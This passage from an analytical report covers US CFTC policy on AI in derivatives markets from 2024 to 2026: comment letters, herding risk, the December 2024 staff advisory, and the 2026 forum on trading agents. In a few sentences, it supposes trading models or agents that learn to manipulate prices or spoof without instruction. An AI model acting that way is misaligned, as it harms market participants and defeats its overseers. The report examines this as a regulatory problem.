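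IATP wanted outside auditors with access to the models, and it anticipated the objection that this would expose proprietary information. When NIST tests face recognition software, companies let it run their programs through a controlled connection without sharing the code. An auditor could test a trading model the same way, by feeding it invented market data and recording its orders. That would address most of the concern about trade secrets, though an auditor who ran enough tests might still work out a valuable strategy.

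### Herding and the Flash Crash

Better Markets warned that firms with similar AI strategies could amplify a shock instead of absorbing it. Public Citizen traced the danger to reliance on a few suppliers of data or models, and noted that sudden price swings can wipe out traders' margin. An invented example from the wheat market shows how these pieces could fit together:

1. Ten funds buy a forecasting model from the same vendor. On its advice, each holds 1,000 wheat futures, which gain if the price rises from $6.00.
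2. A crop report comes out. The model lowers its forecast, and all ten funds try to sell within the same minute.
3. Buyers take half of the 10,000 contracts and then withdraw. The price drops to $5.80, further than the report alone would justify.
4. Each fund still holds 500 contracts. At 5,000 bushels each, it owes $500,000 for the fall in price. The clearing house sees a more volatile market and raises the deposit from $2,000 to $3,000 a contract, which costs each fund another $500,000.
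5. Funds that lack the cash must sell more, and the price falls again. A flour mill that bought futures to fix its costs now has to find money as well, although it has never used the model.

The second step is the doubtful one, because funds with the same model may have different positions, limits and amounts of cash, and some may use its forecast to bet against the others. S&P Global Commodity Insights argued that dependence on one supplier is less of a problem with language models, because users instruct them in plain English and can switch easily. Better Markets itself conceded that AI might react to unusual events more sensibly than older programs do, but thought the remaining failures could be larger.

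For evidence, Public Citizen listed banks that herded into Latin American debt, savings institutions that herded into commercial property, and the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 crash. These cases show that financial firms often make the same mistake together, even without a shared AI model.

Both groups also relied on the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 600 points and recovered within twenty minutes. Better Markets used it to show that automated systems adjust poorly to conditions their designers did not expect. Public Citizen focused more on how experts disagreed afterwards about the role of high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs. Within days CME doubted that these traders had caused or worsened the fall, but a year later the international regulators' body IOSCO called them a contributing factor. Another explanation was their absence, because they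 might have bought as prices fell. Public Citizen argued that if investigators could not settle the matter for programs that people had written, they would do worse with models that nobody can interpret.

That is a good argument for keeping detailed records. But the crash is poor evidence of herding by AI, because in the official account it began with one large sell order that a single program was executing. It shows how quickly a fall in prices can cause further falls (steps 3 to 5), but is little help in judging whether shared models would start one.

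The main industry groups did not discuss herding. WFE discussed the related problem of dependence on a few technology companies and thought it was too early to know whether the risk would materialize. The silence of CME and ICE is the most disappointing, because they could have checked whether their customers' automated orders were becoming more alike. IATP suggested that CFTC staff join a working group under the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators.

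### What the letters revealed about actual use

CFTC staff had put trading first in their list of AI uses, but they learned almost nothing about it from the comments. The joint letter's signatories described uses of AI as "commercially sensitive" and said only that FIA's members "may utilize" it, now or later, for purposes such as transcription, hedging, trading strategies and compliance. Cboe praised AI's potential but named no specific use of its own. The firms that gave details mostly described office work.

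| Commenter | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Scores alerts about possible market manipulation and closes those below a threshold | Set the threshold and review the rest |
| S&P Global Commodity Insights | Processes the bids and offers used to assess commodity prices | Confirm the result before publication |
| Theta Lake | Searches recorded calls, chats and video for signs of misconduct | Review the passages it flags |
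| Robinhood | Suggests answers to customers' problems | Approve, edit or reject each answer |

Coinbase gave the fullest account. Its surveillance system starts with deliberately cautious settings, so it produces many false alarms about spoofing and similar tactics. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each alert is to be real, and software closes most of the false ones without human review. This saves labor, but the model could give a new kind of manipulation a low score, and nobody would review it. Coinbase reported "substantial efficiency gains" but no error rates. The system also runs on Coinbase's spot cryptocurrency market, which is not registered with the CFTC. Coinbase's futures exchange planned to use machine learning to adjust its alerts later.

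Theta Lake gave the example of transcription software that turns "vanilla rate swap" into "Fanella rates what". A keyword search would miss this, but Theta Lake's model can still identify the conversation as being about derivatives. Robinhood had bought ChatGPT for all its full-time employees and was considering a chatbot for customers.

WFE told the CFTC that AI currently "informs or complements human action, it does not replace it". Coinbase's automatic closing of alerts is a counterexample, as is algorithmic trading, which WFE had classed as AI a few pages earlier and which sends orders without human approval.

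The industry's main proposal was for the CFTC to regulate AI use by use. The agency would need to know the uses to do that, so the industry weakened its proposal by saying little about them. Public Citizen complained that the lack of detail made it hard to criticize current practice or suggest better oversight. It cited a 22-page report on AI in banking from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association that had also written to the CFTC. By Public Citizen's count, the report contained two uses, and for one of them it said only that banks "are using, or are considering using" AI.

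## What the agency did from 2024 to 2026

CFTC staff took more than seven months to respond to the comments. In the meantime, the agency's outside advisers and one of its commissioners proposed more ambitious steps than staff eventually took.

### The proposals of spring 2024

On 2 May 2024, eight days after the comment period closed, the Technology Advisory Committee released a report on responsible AI in financial markets. Its authors can hardly have had time to use the letters. They defined responsible AI by five properties, which Global Trading's *CFTC technology committee makes 'responsible' AI recommendations* lists as fairness, robustness, transparency, explainability and privacy. They also made five recommendations to the CFTC, as summarized in Akin Gump's *CFTC TAC Advances Recommendations to CFTC on Responsible AI in Financial Markets* (2024) and Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC's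 Report Calls for Engagement and Development of AI Risk Management Frameworks*:

1. Hold a public roundtable to learn which kinds of AI the industry uses.
2. Consider adopting a framework for managing AI risks in the sector, covering both how well models work and how they might harm customers.
3. Make an inventory of the existing regulations that bear on AI.
4. Align AI policy with other agencies.
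5. Build up the CFTC's own AI expertise.

Readers disagreed about whether the committee wanted to make any of NIST's voluntary risk framework binding. Brookings' *Responsible AI use in global financial markets* (2024), on the work of co-author Nicol Turner Lee, describes a roundtable that would encourage firms to adopt the framework. The law firm Mintz (2024) thought the committee also wanted a rulemaking to make parts of it binding. Brokers could ignore encouragement but not a binding rule, though such a rule would have to specify details that NIST had left to each firm.

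Johnson told the committee about her own plans at the same meeting, in Johnson (2024), *Articulating An Agenda For Regulating AI*. She repeated three proposals from an FIA conference: a principles-based framework for AI risks, heavier penalties for people who deliberately misuse AI for fraud or manipulation, and an inter-agency task force. In remarks on the CFTC's website, she named eight members for the task force, including the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the main bank regulators. Soon afterwards, The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that she also wanted an "AI Fraud Enforcement Task Force" of attorneys and investigators inside the CFTC.

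The heavier penalties would have revived the problem of defining AI. If using AI adds to the fine, a court must decide whether the defendant's program was AI, and the defendant has good reason to argue it was ordinary software. Mirror Trading International would have been an awkward case, since its customers lost their money whether or not the trading bot existed. Johnson's proposal also covered only intentional misuse, so it would not have applied to a firm whose model learned to manipulate prices without instruction.

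The inter-agency task force had a stronger rationale, because funds that rely on similar models may sell futures, shares and bonds at the same time, and no single regulator sees all of those markets. Still, it would have been simpler for CFTC staff to join a working group of the existing Financial Stability Oversight Council, as IATP suggested.

In her April speech, published by the CFTC, Johnson said regulators had to survey the markets to understand how firms were using AI. This may have been her most useful idea, because the comment letters had revealed almost nothing about AI in trading, though a voluntary survey might have revealed little more.

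### The advisory of December 2024

On 5 December 2024, four divisions of the CFTC issued the staff advisory, a six-page letter reminding CFTC-regulated entities of duties they already had. Staff expected AI to be used at nearly every stage of a derivatives trade, and most of the letter lists likely uses, each with a requirement that still applies. Staff told firms to assess the risks and update their controls "as appropriate", and warned them not to treat the letter as a compliance checklist.

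| Who | What staff expected AI to do | What the firm must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Predict incoming trades, so that computers can prepare for them and process messages faster | Keep the market open, competitive and efficient, and protect the process by which trading sets prices |
| Exchanges | Detect wash trades, front-running (trading ahead of a customer's order) and other abuses | Keep enough compliance staff and resources to review records and watch trading in real time |
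| Exchanges | Run in systems they build or buy | Follow accepted standards, control seven categories of operational risk, and give CFTC staff advance notice of material changes |
| Clearing houses | Detect cyber intrusions and check computer code | Manage operational risk, including risk from vendors, and give advance notice of material changes |
| Clearing houses | Check whether members follow the rules, and answer their questions through chatbots | Apply the standards for membership and monitor credit exposure to each member |
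| Clearing houses | Validate data, find failed trades and offset positions before settlement | Settle on time and limit exposure to the banks that handle the payments |
| Swap dealers | Calculate and collect margin on swaps that no clearing house guarantees | Confirm that the system performs adequately |
| Fund operators | Update disclosure documents and prepare account statements | Meet all the usual disclosure and reporting rules |
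| Futures commission merchants | Keep account of customers' money | Hold that money separately from the firm's own |

Some of the letter's reminders add little. For example, fund operators already know that an account statement must be accurate even if software drafted it. Other reminders raise substantive questions, which staff mostly did not address.

On the prediction of incoming trades, staff cited the general duty to protect price-setting but did not discuss who may see the forecasts. If an exchange's model predicts that the farmer's broker will sell a large number of wheat futures in the next second, the exchange can use the forecast to prepare its computers. But other traders would pay well for the forecast, because they could sell first.

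An exchange must also keep enough people to monitor its market, but CFTC staff did not say whether better software would let it keep fewer. They also did not say how an exchange should check a system like Coinbase's, which closes low-scoring alerts without human review.

The duty to give advance notice is harder still to apply to models that learn. Exchanges and clearing houses must tell staff about planned changes to automated systems if the changes are material and may affect reliability, security or capacity. Replacing a simple margin formula with a neural network would probably qualify. A model that retrains every night changes a little each time, and nobody plans what the changes will be. After six months, the clearing house may be running a very different model without ever making a change it had to report. Staff could have explained when gradual retraining amounts to a material change,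 which would have addressed part of IATP's complaint that annual audits are too slow for models that change daily.

Staff were clearer about vendors. They wrote that firms must comply whether they deploy AI themselves or through another company, and they cited a regulation under which a clearing house remains responsible for work it outsources. This position appears to conflict with the safe harbor that S&P Global Commodity Insights had requested.

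### What staff left out

The advisory does not discuss AI that decides what to buy or sell, the first use staff had asked about. Spoofing was not among the five kinds of abuse that staff said AI might detect. Staff also did not discuss explainability, bias, conflicts of interest or competition, and they again left out herding.

The strangest omission is clearing-house margin, because staff had used margin in their request to show why explainability matters. In the advisory, they discussed AI margin calculations only for swaps outside clearing houses, and cited the general risk-management requirements for clearing houses. They did not address whether the farmer's broker could demand an explanation when a model raised her deposit.

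Staff also kept the one-sentence definition of AI that commenters had argued over, without responding to them. This did little harm, because no duty in the advisory depends on whether a program counts as AI.

The advisory's omission of trading is understandable. Staff addressed the advisory to registered firms, which excludes many that trade their own money, and had learned little about trading models from the comment letters. But staff could at least have mentioned the general bans on manipulation and spoofing, which apply to everyone.

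### How the commissioners responded

Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, called the advisory "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's technology-neutral approach. The industry had asked for that approach and got most of what it wanted, since the advisory imposed no new duties and set no rules specific to AI. The industry did not get the review it wanted of whether particular rules need updating. In the committee's terms, staff had begun an inventory of existing regulations but had not looked for gaps in them.

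Johnson saw the advisory as one step in a longer discussion. In a statement on the CFTC's website, she again called for higher civil penalties and encouraged the Commission to consider a task force on misconduct carried out with AI. She thought regulators had to strengthen their surveillance as bad actors developed more sophisticated threats.

Staff wrote that changes in the technology could lead them to revise the advisory, issue more guidance or recommend new regulations. The CFTC (2024) announced in its press release that staff intended to monitor firms' use of AI through routine oversight, but in the advisory staff wrote only that they "may" raise AI in examinations. Regular questions from examiners would probably have influenced firms more than the advisory did, because a firm has to answer an examiner.

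### New leadership and a slow restart

President Trump took office and revoked the 2023 executive order on AI less than seven weeks after staff issued the advisory. Staff had cited the order, but the duties they described come from the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's own regulations, so revoking the order did not remove them, and withdrawing the advisory would not either.

The agency's leadership changed too. By early February 2025, Caroline Pham was acting chairman, and the CFTC (2025) announced it would gather the heads of cryptocurrency companies to discuss a pilot program for digital collateral. Trump's first nominee for chairman, the former commissioner Brian Quintenz, had a Senate hearing in June but never took office. The administration withdrew his nomination and in late October chose Michael Selig, the chief counsel of the SEC's crypto task force (Spafford, Liverpool and Rinderer,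 2025, *What You Should Know About the CFTC, Part 3*).

AI returned to the agenda under Selig. On 24 March 2026, nearly two years after the comment period closed, he launched an Innovation Task Force, separate from Behnam's AI task force. According to Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026), the new task force would help develop a regulatory framework for crypto assets, AI and autonomous systems, and prediction markets.

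The agency was further along on crypto than on AI. At the first meeting of its Innovation Advisory Committee, on 20 August, members discussed AI, crypto and prediction markets. According to Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), Selig said there that if Congress did not advance its crypto bill, he would direct staff to move quickly to propose rules under the agency's existing powers. He could in principle have done the same for AI, because the agency does not need a new statute to write rules on testing or recordkeeping at registered firms.

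In August 2026, the CFTC issued a separate request on compute derivatives, which are contracts on the price of computing power. That request does not concern the use of AI in trading. Supporters of these contracts argue that companies spending heavily on data centers have no way to hedge their costs, according to John Lothian News.

### The agency's own AI

The agency was also expanding its own use of AI. In May 2024, Behnam named Ted Kaouk its first chief AI officer. Kaouk, who also signed the advisory as head of the Division of Data, was to carry out the agency's first strategy for data analysis and AI across all its offices. In his December statement, Behnam said the strategy would include staff training and help the small agency monitor risk, examine firms and catch unlawful trading, starting with the projects that offered the best return.

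Johnson later said that the CFTC and other regulators were using AI to find inconsistencies in financial data, unusual results and early signs of misconduct (*CFTC Commissioner Urges Stronger AI Oversight in Financial Services*). On 20 October 2026, Selig told an audience in Washington that the CFTC was building AI to police its markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

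A model can flag a suspicious pattern but cannot prove what the trader intended. Staff raised this problem about exchanges in 2024, and it applies to the agency's own plans too. The CFTC will still need evidence like the instructions Coscia gave his programmer, so AI will probably save more work in choosing cases than in proving them.

### The Frontier Forum

In September 2026, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables called Frontier Forums. The first was on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance". Agentic finance means the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as trades on someone's behalf with little supervision. The agenda that the task force published on 20 October listed the subject as "Super Intelligence" instead. As Alois (2026) explains in *SEC And AI*, this is President Trump's new name for artificial intelligence, so the forum was about AI in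 general, not only machines that surpass people at everything.

The forum took place on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) described an agenda with two sessions. One covered how AI might change trading, price-setting, risk management and oversight in derivatives markets. The other covered agents that carry out transactions for market participants, and which CFTC requirements might apply to them. Staff had left the subject of these sessions out of the advisory.

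Two and a half years earlier, the Technology Advisory Committee had recommended holding this kind of forum. The speakers on EconoTimes' list came mostly from technology and trading companies, with one from the Investment Company Institute, a trade association for investment funds. None came from the nonprofits that had answered the 2024 request, although those groups had written the most about herding and manipulation.

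In his speech, Selig used the example of a refrigerator that earns money by staking the cryptocurrency Ether and puts the proceeds toward groceries (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). Staking means locking up coins to help run the network in return for a reward. Selig asked whether the developer of such an agent should have to register, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its role.

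The difficulty of these questions depends on where the agent trades. For the refrigerator to buy a wheat future, its owner would ordinarily need an account with a futures commission merchant, which would know who the customer was and could block the order. An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and trades on a platform without brokers has no such intermediary, so someone would have to trace the coins back to a person.

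A developer who charges customers for an agent that picks their futures trades looks much like a commodity trading advisor, a type of firm the CFTC already registers. The comparison is weaker for a programmer who publishes free code and never meets the people who use it. Selig's question revives the old dispute over Regulation Automated Trading, but it concerns whoever wrote the software rather than the trader.

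Responsibility may be the hardest of the three. A regulator can penalize a brokerage for poor supervision, but a household has no compliance staff to monitor a refrigerator that trades. If the refrigerator learned to spoof, its owner would probably not know what spoofing was. Holding the developer responsible seems more sensible, at least if the developer sold the agent for trading and could have tested it for manipulation first.

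Selig also described benefits and risks for the market as a whole. He thought agents might give small traders and businesses the risk-management tools that large institutions have, so that a farmer, for example, could hedge her crop without hiring an adviser. But agents could make unexpected choices when markets shift, and their speed could complicate surveillance. Agents built on similar models might also trade in the same direction. Staff had barely discussed this risk, known as herding, in 2024, and it becomes more plausible if millions of small customers rely on agents from a few suppliers. Customers who accept an agent's default settings may behave more alike than funds that share a model, because the funds may still use it differently.

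Before the event, EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) noted that the agenda proposed no rule or policy change. Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance that took account of its risks, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, and asked the industry how the agency should respond to AI in derivatives markets.
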